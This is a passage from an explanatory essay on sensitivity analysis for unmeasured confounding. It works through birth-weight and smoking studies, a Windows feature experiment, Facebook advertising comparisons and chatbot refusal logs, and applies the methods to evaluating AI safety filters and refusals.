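Suppose that both standard deviations are 500 grams, that every woman has a 19% chance of smoking, and that both correlations are −0.1. The first term is −0.1 × 500 × 1.43, or about −72 grams, and the second is about −17. The estimate of −221 would then exaggerate the harm by 88 grams, and the true effect would be −133.

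### One interval for each correlation

The remaining steps are the same as for the filter, except that each shifted interval corresponds to a value of the correlation instead of the bias. The table continues the illustration, using the same correlation for both outcomes and the real study's margin of about 52 grams.

| Correlation | Bias (grams) | Corrected effect (grams) | 95% confidence interval (grams) |
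|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 44 | −265 | −318 to −213 |
| 0 | 0 | −221 | −273 to −168 |
| −0.1 | −88 | −133 | −185 to −80 |
| −0.2 | −177 | −44 | −97 to 8 |

The second row is the standard analysis. If the analyst believes the correlation is between −0.2 and 0.05, the uncertainty interval is the union of the confidence intervals for all correlations in that range, which runs from −318 to 8. Its 95% guarantee depends on both the model and the limits on the correlation being right.

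### Limits from clinical knowledge

Few doctors have an opinion about the correlation between two leftovers. They do have opinions about babies, and Scharfstein and colleagues had argued that certain comparisons make clinical sense. Moosavi and colleagues wrote these as two chains of inequalities. With the average weights of smokers' and non-smokers' babies filled in at the ends, they are:

$$3{,}133<E[Y(0)\mid T{=}1]<3{,}412$$

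$$3{,}133<E[Y(1)\mid T{=}0]<3{,}412$$

According to the first chain, smokers' babies would have weighed more if their mothers had not smoked, but still less than non-smokers' babies. According to the second, non-smokers' babies would have weighed less if their mothers had smoked, but still more than smokers' babies.

The middle terms are unobservable, but the model gives a value for each at every possible correlation. Moosavi and colleagues plotted those values and found the correlations where the curves crossed the two averages. The inequalities hold when ρ₀ is between −0.25 and 0.05 and ρ₁ is between −0.20 and 0.06. With those limits, the union of the confidence intervals runs from −333 to 49 grams.

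The correlation model contributes less to this result than it seems to. The first chain implies that smokers' babies would have averaged between 3,133 and 3,412 grams if their mothers had not smoked, so the effect of smoking on them lies between −278 grams and zero. The second chain gives the same range of effects for non-smokers' babies. The average effect across all babies must therefore lie in this range, whatever the correlations are. Extending the range at each end by the sampling margin of about 52 grams gives −330 to 52 grams, almost exactly the published interval.

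The inequalities guaranteed that the interval would include zero, because they are consistent with smoking having almost no effect and the whole gap coming from other differences between women who smoke and women who don't. They also ruled out harmful effects much larger than the raw gap. A larger sample would hardly narrow the interval. If the averages stayed the same in all 500,000 births, the margin would fall to about 5 grams and the interval would still run from about −283 to 5.

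The 95% guarantee also does not quite hold, because Moosavi and colleagues calculated the limits on the correlations from the same births and then treated them as fixed. Vansteelandt and colleagues point out that when the limits come from the data, the analyst has to allow for their sampling error too.

An uncertainty interval accounts only for confounding and sampling error. Scharfstein and colleagues mention that the birth records include only live births, although smoking raises the risk of miscarriage and stillbirth. Some non-smokers might not have had a live birth if they had smoked, so they would have no birth weight to compare. A chat log has a similar gap if a filter drives some users away, because the sessions they would have had are missing from it.

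### A different answer from the same births

Scharfstein and colleagues started from nearly the same estimate, −223 grams with a confidence interval from −274 to −172. They concluded that smoking probably lowers birth weight by less than 200 grams, whereas Moosavi and colleagues could not rule out a loss of 333 grams.

Scharfstein's team did not use a correlation. They assumed that the missing birth weights follow the same distribution as the observed ones after some reweighting. For non-smokers, had they smoked, the assumption is

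$$f(y\mid X,\text{ non-smokers})\;\propto\; f(y\mid X,\text{ smokers})\;e^{\gamma_1 s_1(y)}$$

where f is the distribution of birth weight under smoking, s₁ is a "tilting function" that determines which weights become more common, and γ₁ determines by how much. Setting γ₁ to zero means no hidden confounding. The team chose the tilting function to match a clinical belief that, among women with the same recorded characteristics, non-smokers' babies would more often have had a healthy weight of 2,500 to 4,000 grams even if their mothers had smoked. A second function expresses the belief that smokers' babies would have been lighter than non-smokers' babies even if nobody had smoked. The clinical comparisons described earlier then limited γ₁ to at most 0.003 and γ₀ to at least −0.006.

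The two teams therefore applied similar beliefs to different groups. Moosavi and colleagues compared all smokers with all non-smokers. Smokers' records already predict lighter babies, so the inequalities can hold overall even if hidden factors slightly favour smokers among women with the same records. This is why Moosavi and colleagues' limits include small positive correlations. Scharfstein and colleagues ruled this out by assuming that hidden factors disadvantage smokers within each group of similar women. Under that assumption, correcting for hidden confounding can only shrink the estimated harm.

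Most of the 133-gram gap between −333 and −200 has two sources. About 55 grams is the margin for sampling error, which only the first figure includes. Another 57 grams comes from the positive correlations, which let the effect grow from −221 to the raw difference of −278. The remaining 21 grams seems to reflect a judgement by Scharfstein and colleagues that hidden factors must explain at least some of the estimate.

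Moosavi and colleagues give related reasons, noting that their range includes the case of no hidden confounding and that of Scharfstein and colleagues does not. They also object that Scharfstein and colleagues used clinical beliefs twice, to choose the tilting functions and to limit γ, and that nobody knows how other tilting functions would have changed the answer. The methods also differ because reweighting can only make observed birth weights more or less common, and cannot produce a birth weight that never occurred in the observed group.

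Scharfstein and colleagues have the better argument about the direction of the bias. Poor diet, other drug use and hardship are all likely to go with smoking and lighter babies, even among women with the same education and age. If Moosavi and colleagues had ruled out positive correlations, the lower end of their interval would have been −273 instead of −333. But the figure of 200 grams goes further than this belief supports, because −200 is well inside the confidence interval that assumes no hidden confounding.

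The teams agree about the other end of the interval, since some of the values that Scharfstein and colleagues consider plausible are also consistent with no effect of smoking. They still conclude that smoking does harm, because laboratory and clinical studies, which are separate from the birth records, show that nicotine and carbon monoxide reduce the oxygen supply to the fetus.

### How the intervals perform in simulations

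Moosavi and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the true answer. They generated 500 datasets for each combination of sample size and correlation ρ, with as many recorded variables as people. They gave the method the true ρ, so this tested whether the bias formula works when the analyst guesses ρ exactly right.

For correlations up to 0.4, the 95% intervals contained the true value at least 91% of the time. With a correlation of 0.8, the coverage of the first version of the method fell as the sample grew, from 80% with 500 people to 60% with 1,000 and 39% with 1,500.

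The cause was the estimate of σ, which the method took from the spread of the residuals among treated people. Selection into treatment reduces that spread. When half of the people are treated and ρ is 0.8, the estimate is about 23% too small, so the method removes only about 77% of the bias, and more data narrows the interval without moving it closer to the truth. When ρ is 0.2, the estimate is only about 1% too small.

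Since the formula for the shrinkage is known, Moosavi and colleagues could correct for it. With a correlation of 0.8 and 1,500 people, the correction raised coverage from 39% to 84%. In the version published in 2025, which used new simulations, coverage rose from 40% to 87%. They also tried data in which the leftover inclination did not follow a bell curve, and the corrected intervals covered the truth 81% of the time in the same setting. For correlations of 0.4 or less, wrongly assuming a bell curve made little difference.

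### Fixing the correlation or fixing the bias

The mathematical guarantee for these intervals has an odd condition, that ρ must shrink towards zero as the sample grows. The analyst has to estimate some of the quantities in the bias formula, including each person's chance of treatment. With many recorded variables and flexible models, those estimates usually improve more slowly than the confidence interval narrows. If ρ stayed fixed, the error in the estimated bias would therefore exceed the interval's margin in a large enough sample. That error is proportional to ρ, so shrinking ρ keeps it small enough. The uncorrected version of the method requires √n × ρ³ to approach zero, so ρ must at least halve each time the sample grows a hundredfold.

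We have no reason to expect real confounding to shrink as a log grows. If cautious people prefer the filter, they prefer it just as strongly in a log of 100 million conversations as in a log of 10,000. Moosavi and colleagues argue that only a little confounding should remain in a well-designed study that records all the major confounders, and that without such a design a causal reading is doubtful anyway. They add that very large databases may let researchers account for more background characteristics. Neither defence helps much with chat logs. A longer log usually records the same variables for more conversations, and the confounders that matter most, such as what the user intends, are not among them.

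As an alternative, Moosavi and colleagues suggest making the bias itself the sensitivity parameter. The analyst then states limits on b in grams or percentage points, as in the filter example, and has no bias formula to estimate. The condition on ρ no longer applies. They think the bias is harder to interpret than a correlation, which has no units and can be discussed with specialists in the subject.

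Their own study is only weak evidence for that. The clinical knowledge they used was about average birth weights, and they had to translate it into correlations. A limit on b would have been closer to what the clinicians believed. Correlations do have an advantage when the outcome is an unfamiliar score, because few people know whether a bias of 3 points is large.

### Applying the formula to a rare harm

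In the filter example, half of the conversations had the filter and the log contained no other information, so g(X) is zero for everyone and λ is 0.80. For a yes/no outcome with rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.140 for the 2% harm rate with the filter and 0.171 for the 3% rate without it. With the same correlation in both groups, the bias is

$$b=\rho\times 0.80\times(0.140+0.171)\approx 0.25\,\rho$$

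A bias of −1 percentage point therefore requires a correlation of only about −0.04, and the limits of ±1.5 points correspond to correlations of about ±0.06.

When harm is rare, even a powerful confounder produces a small correlation, so a correlation of −0.04 does not mean that hidden confounding can be ignored. That figure comes from the population in which the filter does nothing, where reckless users have five times the harm rate of other users and are half as common in the filtered group as in the unfiltered one. Recklessness has a correlation of only about 0.12 with harm, because most reckless users' conversations also end without harm. Its correlation with the inclination to switch on the filter is about −0.31, and the product of the two correlations is about −0.04.

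Small correlations can overturn results for common outcomes too, if the effect is modest. Genbäck and de Luna studied 12,842 women aged 50 or over in 13 European countries to see whether eating at least three full meals a day protected their grip strength. The women lost an average of 0.85 kilograms of grip over two years, and regular eaters appeared to lose about 0.26 kilograms less, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.45. Allowing correlations of up to 0.02 in either direction widened the interval to between −0.11 and 0.62. Genbäck and de Luna saw no reason to consider this much hidden confounding unrealistic, and called the result inconclusive.

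The model also fits a rare yes/no harm poorly. Moosavi and colleagues state in the 2025 version that their method is for continuous outcomes, such as weight. It assumes a straight-line relation between the leftovers, which can produce a harm rate below zero. If ρ₀ is below about −0.11 in the filter example, the formula implies that the filter's users would have had a negative rate of harm without it. With the lower limit from the birth weight study, −0.25, the rate would be −3.8%. The formula is a reasonable approximation for correlations as small as −0.04, but an analyst could easily choose limits that imply impossible rates without noticing.

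An odds ratio is a better parameter for this kind of outcome because it keeps the estimated rate between 0% and 100%. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes a family of methods in which the sensitivity parameter is the log of the odds ratio between treatment and a potential outcome, and subject experts judge which values are plausible. The reweighting method of Scharfstein and colleagues reduces to this when the outcome is yes or no. The analyst multiplies the odds of harm observed in one group by an assumed factor to get the odds that the other group would have had under the same conditions.

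Suppose that, with or without the filter, people who didn't choose it have k times the odds of harm of people who did. If k is 1, the effect is the observed −1 point. If k is about 1.5, the filter does nothing. If k is 2, the filter raises harm by about 0.7 points, since the unfiltered group would have had a harm rate of 3.9% with the filter and the filtered group 1.5% without it. A safety team can discuss whether harm is one and a half times as likely among people who leave the filter off. A correlation of −0.04 expresses the same hypothesis but makes it sound less serious than it is.

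### Finding a substitute for clinical knowledge

The inequalities from the birth weight study have counterparts for the filter. One pair represents the assumption that people who choose the filter are at least as careful as people who don't, and so would have no more harm under the same conditions. The other represents the assumption that the filter doesn't raise the average rate of harm in either group. Together, the two pairs put the effect between −1 point and zero.

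The second pair of inequalities assumes most of what the developer wants to find out. In the pregnancy study, doctors had independent physiological evidence that smoking doesn't make babies heavier. A developer may have tests showing that the filter blocks dangerous replies, but those tests don't measure what blocked users do next. Without the second pair, the upper end of the range rises from zero to +49.5 points, the same as in the worst-case bounds.

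Another option is to benchmark against recorded confounders. McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, observe that researchers usually make this comparison after the main analysis and rarely account for its uncertainty. They build the comparison and its uncertainty into the sensitivity model, which can make a finding look more or less robust than the usual approach does. They also illustrate their method with mothers' smoking and birth weight. For a chat service, how useful the benchmark is depends on what the company records. Account age is a poor stand-in for the user's intentions, and the log in the filter example has no recorded confounders to compare with.

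A user's own history would probably be more informative, because it would replace a guess about how careful people are with a measurement of how much harm they used to encounter. If the service kept conversations from before the filter existed, it could compare the rate of harmful conversations among people who later switched it on with the rate among everyone else. Suppose the rates were 2.6% and 3%. If nothing else had changed, the filter's users would have had a rate of 2.6% without it, and the effect on them would be −0.6 points instead of −1.

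An account's earlier harm rate can also mislead, because people often change a setting in response to a change in their lives. A parent might switch on the filter the day after finding an alarming conversation on a child's account. The earlier rate would then overstate the harm to expect without the filter if the conversation was a one-off, and understate it if the child's situation was getting worse.

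## A Windows feature release: log estimates checked against an experiment

We don't know how much smoking lowered birth weights in Pennsylvania, so we can't say which team's interval was better. A Windows feature release offers a rare chance to check this kind of estimate. Microsoft switched the feature on for a random selection of devices and let other users turn it on themselves. Young and Dillon estimated its effect from the volunteers, as an analyst with only a log would have to, and compared their estimates with the experiment's results.

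They did this for two outcomes. The first estimate from the volunteers matched the experiment. The second was off by 11 percentage points, even though it appeared much more robust than the first in a standard sensitivity analysis.

### Two releases of one feature

The data come from the first two weeks of December 2022. The feature had been available for some months, but users had to find it in the settings and few had done so. For the experiment, Microsoft took 435,170 privately owned devices whose users had not turned the feature on, switched it on for a random 2.6% of them, and withheld the option from the rest. Microsoft chose the opt-in sample by the same criteria, except that it included people who had already turned the feature on. They had done so on 4.5% of the sample's 445,286 devices.

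The records include how long each device and its web browsers were in use over two weeks, the user's past engagement, the region, the type of user (such as a gamer or a developer), the manufacturer and three technical specifications. They do not include earlier values of either outcome.

Microsoft disguised the feature and the outcomes so that it could publish the data. The targeted outcome is a yes/no measure of performance that Microsoft designed the feature to change. The general outcome is a numerical measure of performance that the feature might change as a side effect. A higher value of either outcome is not necessarily better.

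### The general outcome

In the opt-in sample, the general outcome was 1.21 higher on devices with the feature than on devices without it. Before adjusting for the recorded variables, Young and Dillon dropped devices whose predicted chance of having the feature was below 2.6% or above 97.4%, because these had too few similar devices in the other group. This removed 32% of the sample, almost all of it devices without the feature, and cut the raw difference to 0.55. They then applied AIPW, tuning each prediction model for accuracy on data not used to train it and averaging 50 versions of each. The resulting estimate was 0.21, the same as in the experiment.

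The careful tuning was necessary. With its default settings, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, produced some enormous weights and gave an estimate of −55 with a standard error of 84. A poorly tuned neural network did no better than the raw comparison.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks because both estimates were imprecise. The standard errors were 0.056 for the opt-in estimate and 0.077 for the experiment, so the two could have differed by almost 0.19 through chance alone. A hidden bias of 0.1, half the size of the effect, would probably have gone unnoticed.

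The experimental figure also depends on the recorded variables. Without adjustment, the experiment gives 0.43 for all devices and 0.31 for the trimmed sample. Young and Dillon adjusted it too, explaining that a randomised sample doesn't need this in theory but that it can make the result more stable. They report that the differences between the groups are small enough to pass the usual balance check, but chance can hardly explain them. Highly engaged users owned 49.5% of the devices that received the feature and 44.9% of the others. With about 11,500 devices in the smaller group, that gap is almost ten standard errors. Something besides the random draw must have affected which devices counted as treated, perhaps because a device had to be in use to receive the feature. Adjusting for usage was therefore sensible, but it means that the experimental figure relies on some of the same variables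 as the estimate it is supposed to check.

### The targeted outcome

Without the feature, 98.6% of devices had the targeted outcome. The feature reduced that rate by 54% according to the best estimates from the opt-in sample, and by 43% according to the experiment. (Each figure is nearly the same in percentage points, because the starting rate is close to 100%.) All five estimators that Young and Dillon tried gave about the same answer as the raw comparison.

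Young and Dillon suspect one or more hidden confounders. Among devices with the feature, the recorded variables barely predicted the targeted outcome. Given one device that had the outcome and one that did not, the best model identified the one that had it 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The product team had supplied a set of variables that it uses in many analyses. Young and Dillon think this set covered what drives general performance but missed something specific to the targeted metric.

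Devices without the feature had the outcome 98.6% of the time in both samples, but among devices with it, the rate was 60.1% in the experiment and 45.4% for the volunteers. The log estimate may therefore have been wrong because the volunteers' devices responded more strongly. In the experiment, the feature reduced the outcome more on devices that people used more, and volunteers used their devices more than other people did. Adjustment can account for recorded usage, but not for an unrecorded trait that works the same way. The treatment may also have differed slightly, since the volunteers had chosen the feature, may have had it for months, and had kept it on.

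If the people who opted in responded more strongly to the feature than others would, 54% could be close to the true effect on them but wrong for everyone else. The experiment cannot test this because it excluded people who had already opted in. For a developer deciding whether to give the feature to all users, the relevant figure is 43%.

### How much bias a missing variable can cause

Without an experiment, an analyst would have had to judge the two estimates by a sensitivity analysis. Young and Dillon used a method from *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021). Unlike the correlation model for birth weights, this method does not assume normal distributions and linear relationships.

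AIPW relies on two things that a missing variable can spoil. One is the predicted outcome, g. The other is the weight, α, which is 1/e for a treated unit and −1/(1 − e) for an untreated one, where e is the chance of treatment. Write g_s and α_s for the versions that use only the recorded variables, and g and α for the versions the analyst would have used if the log had also contained the hidden confounder. If θ is the true effect and θ_s is the value that the estimator converges to, then

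$$\theta-\theta_s=E\bigl[(g-g_s)(\alpha-\alpha_s)\bigr]$$

The gap is the average product of the two errors, so even a hidden variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome causes no bias if the errors are unrelated.

The average product depends on the size of each error and on the correlation between them. Chernozhukov and colleagues measure each size against something the analyst can estimate, which gives

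$$|\theta-\theta_s|=|\rho|\,C_Y\,C_D\,S$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the two errors. C_Y² is the share of the outcome's remaining variation that the hidden variable would explain, after accounting for the treatment and the recorded variables. C_D² is the proportion by which the hidden variable would increase the average of 1/(e(1 − e)), a quantity that grows as the chance of treatment gets closer to 0 or 1. The analyst has to assume upper limits for these three numbers, and the formula gives an upper limit on the bias.

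The analyst can estimate the last factor, S, from the log:

$$S=\sqrt{E\bigl[(Y-g_s)^2\bigr]\;E\bigl[\alpha_s^2\bigr]}$$

It is smaller when the recorded variables predict the outcome well, because less variation is left for a hidden variable to explain. It is larger when those variables predict the treatment well, because the estimate then depends on the few units whose treatment was hard to predict.

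In the filter example, a confounder that explains little of the variation in harm accounts for the filter's entire apparent effect. In the population where the filter does nothing, S is 0.31 and the correlation ρ is 0.99. If the log had recorded who was reckless, that variable would have explained only 1.4% of the leftover variation in harm, and C_D² would have been 7.3%. Multiplying ρ, the square roots of these two percentages, and S gives 0.99 × 0.12 × 0.27 × 0.31, or 1 percentage point, which is the size of the apparent effect.

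A common alternative limits how far a hidden factor could shift the odds of treatment. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that such a limit must hold for every individual, whereas their own limit only has to hold on average. This helps with chat logs, where a few people might switch on a filter for reasons nothing in the log could predict.

### Robustness values and benchmarks

Few people could say whether 7.3% is a plausible value for C_D². The robustness value condenses the sensitivity analysis into a single percentage. It is the smallest share R of the leftover variation that a hidden confounder would have to explain, in both the outcome and the treatment, to bring the estimate to zero. For the treatment, a share of R corresponds to C_D² = R/(1 − R), so R solves

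$$|\rho|\,S\,\frac{R}{\sqrt{1-R}}=|\theta_s|$$

The filter's robustness value is 3.2% when ρ is at its maximum of 1. A stricter version measures how strong the confounding would have to be for the confidence interval, instead of the estimate, to reach zero.

The analyst still has to decide whether a confounder of that strength is plausible. Chernozhukov and colleagues show one way to do this in a study of 401(k) plans, retirement accounts that some American employers offer. People whose employers offered a plan had $19,559 more in net financial assets than other people, and adjusting for income, age and similar variables reduced the gap to about $9,000. The suspected confounder was the firm's generosity, because many employers also add money to their workers' accounts. Chernozhukov and colleagues estimated how much difference the largest typical contributions could make over three years,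 and concluded that firm generosity would explain about 4% of the variation in assets and 3% of the variation in eligibility that remained after adjustment. Both are below the strict robustness value of 5.4%. With a confounder of that strength, the bias would be at most about $4,200, and the lower confidence limit would still be about $2,500. Nobody ran an experiment to check this, but the argument at least concerns a particular confounder and how it works.

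Benchmarking against recorded variables is more common because it requires less thought about the subject. For both outcomes, with ρ set to 0.5, Young and Dillon removed one variable at a time and measured how much explanatory power the models lost.

For the general outcome, the robustness value was 1.31%, or 0.60% in the strict version. Total device usage, the strongest recorded variable, explained 2.3% of the leftover variation in the outcome and 1.3% in the treatment. A hidden confounder that strong could push the estimate past zero, so the finding looks fragile. But this conclusion depends heavily on the assumed correlation, ρ. For device usage itself, ρ was only 0.10, which would make the bias about a fifth as large.

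For the targeted outcome, the robustness value was about 74.8%. No recorded variable explained more than about 0.3% of the leftover variation in this outcome. Young and Dillon considered that too weak a benchmark, so they used the strength of device usage for the general outcome instead. Even a confounder that strong would have moved the estimate by only about one point.

| | General outcome | Targeted outcome |
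|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 0.21 | 43% decline |
| Adjusted estimate from opt-in sample | 0.21 | 54% decline |
| Robustness value | 1.31% | 74.8% |
| Effect of adding the benchmark confounder | could reverse the sign | about 1 point |

The sensitivity analysis therefore cast doubt on the correct estimate and supported the wrong one. An ignorance interval built from the benchmark would have put the decline in the targeted outcome between roughly 53% and 55%, far from the experimental answer of 43%. The robustness value implies that, with ρ kept at 0.5, a hidden confounder would have to explain about 26% of the leftover variation in both the outcome and the treatment to account for an 11-point error. That is more than ten times as much as device usage explained of either.

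The robustness value reversed the order because it measures how far an estimate is from zero, relative to the leftover variation, and doesn't measure bias. The feature changed the general outcome by only 0.03 standard deviations, so almost any confounder could have cancelled the effect. The true change in the targeted outcome was 3.6 standard deviations, so the estimate was still far from zero despite an error of nearly one standard deviation.

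Benchmarking is meant to indicate how large the bias is, and it failed here for a different reason. It assumes that the variables the company left out matter no more than the ones it recorded. That might be reasonable if the company had chosen its variables with this outcome in mind, but the Windows team used a standard list. The list predicted the outcome so badly that it was a poor guide to the strength of the missing variables.

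### When the sign is enough

Both the experiment and the opt-in data show a large decline in the targeted outcome, and the sensitivity analysis correctly indicated that another confounder was unlikely to change that, so Young and Dillon do not regard the result as a failure of the analysis. When they divided the devices into groups by how strongly the feature affected them, the opt-in data also ranked the groups correctly. That ranking would help a company decide who should get a scarce or expensive treatment first.

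They have a point. If a filter has almost no drawbacks, the developer only needs to know that it reduces harm. But most safety measures have drawbacks. Suppose a filter also blocks legitimate requests, and the developer will keep it only if it cuts harm by at least half. With an estimate of 54%, the developer would keep the filter even though the true reduction was 43%. The size also matters if the developer plans to relax another safeguard in reliance on the filter. The remaining harm would be 57% of the original level instead of the expected 46%, or about a quarter more than planned. The errors can be worse for particular groups. Among the devices that the feature affected least, the decline was about 23 points in the experiment and 41 points in the opt-in data.

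Young and Dillon accept that the size of the effect matters when a treatment is costly, and they recommend testing the estimate against a value other than zero, such as the cost of the treatment. The robustness value can be used for this because Chernozhukov and colleagues define it for any target value. But with this test, the developer with the 50% threshold would still have thought the conclusion was safe, because the benchmark confounder moves the estimate by one point and the threshold is four points away.

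They also recommend checking how well the recorded variables predict the outcome. This check would have signaled a problem here, but it is not reliable. Variables also predict an outcome badly when it depends mostly on chance, and then there may be no hidden confounder.

### Older comparisons with experiments

Researchers have been making paired comparisons like this since 1986, when the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the control group in a randomised trial of an American job-training programme with people from national surveys. He found that many standard methods could not reproduce the trial's result. Young and Dillon repeated the exercise with their own precautions. With one survey as the source of the comparison group, four estimators put the programme's effect on annual earnings between about $1,100 and $2,400, compared with $1,761 in the trial. With the other survey, three estimators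 gave a gain of about $1,000 and the fourth gave a loss of about $1,300, compared with a gain of $1,775 in the trial. Few people in the surveys were similar enough to the trainees to make suitable comparisons. Sensitivity analysis did better on these data than on the Windows data. In an earlier study by Imbens and Xu, the estimates it rated most fragile were also the furthest from the trial's result.

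Agreement between an experiment and an adjusted estimate can also be weak evidence that the adjustment removed bias. In a 2008 study, researchers randomly assigned some of their 445 participants to maths or vocabulary exercises and let the others choose. They concluded that adjusted results can approximate randomised ones. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, point out that the unadjusted results were already statistically indistinguishable from the randomised ones, so the study did not show that there was any bias to remove.

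Researchers also use "benchmarking" to mean comparing observational estimates with trials. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) briefly reviews this work, including results on the limits of what a trial can validate. It also lists methods that check for hidden confounding by comparing several observational studies with each other, without trial data, though these methods require their own assumptions.

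### Advertising on Facebook

Online advertising has produced many more comparisons, with much larger samples. In a Facebook advertising experiment, the control group never sees the advertisement. The test group is eligible to see it, but only some of its members do. An analyst can estimate the effect as if there had been no experiment, by comparing the people in the test group who saw the advertisement with those who did not, and then check the estimate against the real effect, measured using the control group. The results are usually given as "lift", the percentage by which the advertisement increased purchases or some other action among the people who saw it.

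Facebook's software shows advertisements to the people it predicts will respond, so the confounding is severe even though users do not choose to see them. The table gives three of the 15 campaigns analysed in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018). The last column covers five methods that used the fullest set of user data.

| Campaign | Lift in the experiment | Raw comparison | Adjusted estimates |
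|---|---|---|---|
| Study 4 | 73% | 316% | 37% to 100% |
| Study 9 | 2.4% | 4,074% | 1,306% to 1,724% |
| Study 15 | 2.4% | 126% | −14% to −12% |

In half of the studies, the estimates were off by a factor of three whichever method Gordon and colleagues used. In Study 15, all five adjusted estimates had the wrong sign, so an advertiser would have concluded that a successful campaign had driven customers away. The estimates from the Windows data had the right sign, but a developer cannot rely on that in general.

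Gordon and colleagues also asked how strong a hidden variable would need to be to explain the errors. For some campaigns, it would have to explain more than all the recorded variables combined. Benchmarking against the strongest single variable would have badly underestimated the bias there too.

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tests whether better data and newer methods solve the problem. It covers 663 experiments, with more than 5,000 user features and deep learning models for the predictions. Its best method, double machine learning, is closely related to AIPW.

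| Outcome | Median lift in experiments | Median lift from double machine learning | Median error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 115 |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 103 |
| Purchases | 5% | 24% | 57 |

Adjustment brought the estimate closer to the experimental result in about four-fifths of cases, but about three-quarters of the adjusted estimates still differed from it by more than chance would explain. The median experiment had 7.3 million users, so sampling error was seldom the main problem.

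Gordon and colleagues think the error comes more from the data than from the models. Each time someone opens a page, Facebook runs an auction to choose which ads to show, using information about that user at that moment. The company typically doesn't keep this information, because storing it for billions of auctions a day would be very expensive. The 5,000 features describe the users but don't include the information used in each auction. Gordon and colleagues mention a researcher, Tunuguntla, who built his own system for bidding on advertising space, so he could record the details of each bid. His estimate matched the experimental result.

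This suggests that the developer of a chat service could avoid unmeasured confounders without running an experiment, by logging everything its software uses to decide which conversations get a safety measure, such as a classifier's risk score. If the software makes that decision and users have no say in it, nothing outside the log influences the choice. The remaining problem is overlap, which fails if the software applies the measure to every conversation with a score above 0.8 and to no others. Facebook's auctions involve more chance, because the winner depends partly on who else is bidding and how much of their budgets they have already spent.

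### Adjusting for past behaviour

Adjustment worked much better in the study by Eckles and Bakshy, which also used Facebook data. They estimated how much more likely people are to share a link after seeing that a friend has shared it. Friends tend to have similar interests, so someone might have shared the link anyway. In the experiment, Facebook hid some friends' posts from some users at random. Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the randomised control group with 677 million observations of people who had not seen a friend share the link.

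The raw comparison overstated the friends' influence by 320%. Adjusting for demographic variables such as age removed little of this bias. Adjusting for a measure of past behaviour closely related to sharing the link removed 91% of it, and a model with more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97%. The final estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one. Because the samples were so large, this match is much stronger evidence than the one in the Windows data.

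The Windows analysis may have failed partly because its records lacked earlier values of the targeted outcome. But including such history doesn't guarantee accurate estimates. The larger advertising study included each user's relevant activity over the previous 30 days, and its estimates were still far off. A person's habits may predict fairly well which links their friends will show them, but be much less useful for explaining why an ad auction picked them at a particular time.

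For a safety measure, the closest equivalent is each user's earlier rate of harmful conversations, as already suggested for the filter. Eckles and Bakshy warn that their result is less encouraging for rare or new behaviours, and the harms that worry developers most are often both rare and new. Most people who will have a dangerous conversation next month have never had one before, and a jailbreak that began circulating last week won't appear in any user's earlier logs.

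## Refusals in chatbot logs: chance variation in a model's answers

Experiments like the ones at Microsoft and Facebook are rare, but chat logs contain unplanned randomness. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. Kireyev uses this variation in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M to estimate how refusals affect users.

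Kireyev's outcome is whether the user sends another message after the model's first reply. The study does not measure whether refusals prevent harm, and having fewer users continue could be good or bad for safety. His main interest is commercial, since companies that build products on other firms' models may lose customers when those models refuse. But a safety team could try the same design with a different outcome, such as whether the model's next reply is harmful.

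A randomised test of refusals would require letting a model answer risky requests that it would normally refuse. Companies that access a model only through its provider can't adjust its refusals, and nobody can now run a test on the people who used GPT-4 in 2023.

### How chance affects refusals

A language model writes its reply one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely pieces come up. If a reply could plausibly begin with either an apology or an answer, a single draw can decide whether the user gets a refusal.

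Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's replies to the same harmful prompt vary. Four small open models each received 876 prompts 20 times, at four temperatures, and another model classified the replies as refusals, partial answers or full answers. The classification changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. Chance matters, but most prompts got the same kind of reply every time.

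Suppose two people, one cautious and one reckless, send the same first message to the same model with the same settings. The model receives only the text, so their characters cannot affect which of them gets a refusal. Users' traits can affect refusals only through what they write, and the log contains all of that. This is a much better starting point than the optional filter, which cautious people could choose to switch on.

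### Comparing similar prompts

Kireyev's data contain 354,127 conversations, divided into 19 groups by model and source. Nine groups come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, three from ordinary WildChat traffic and seven from a WildChat sample that he selected for risky prompts. Within each group, he analysed only conversations whose first message scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates how risky a text is. Most refusals occur in these conversations.

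A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, labelled each first reply as a refusal or not. When OpenAI's content filter blocked the labelling request, Kireyev used WildGuard, an open classifier, instead. The two models' labels matched on 89% of the first replies that both labelled.

Few prompts are exact duplicates, so Kireyev measured how similar two prompts are by comparing their embeddings, the lists of numbers that encode their meaning. A similarity score of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. In the main matched analysis, Kireyev paired each refused prompt with an answered one that had a similarity of at least 0.7 and a risk score within 0.01 of the refused prompt's, and excluded refused prompts with no such match.

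Ten conversations with the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo contain the same request, word for word, for an imaginary episode of *Encanto* in which a character hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and answered once. The answered conversation and one of the refused ones form a matched pair.

The study's main estimates come from AIPW rather than from these pairs. AIPW uses every risky conversation in a group, adjusts for the embedding and the risk score, and estimates the effect of refusal on the conversations that the model refused. In most of the WildChat groups, the prompt predicts refusal well. Given one refused and one answered conversation, the propensity model correctly identifies the refused one about 90% of the time. The main estimates therefore depend heavily on adjusting correctly for differences between prompts, like any other observational estimate. The pairs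 of near-duplicates come closer to a natural experiment, but there are far fewer of them. GPT-3.5-turbo's risky WildChat conversations include 2,613 refusals but only 739 matched pairs.

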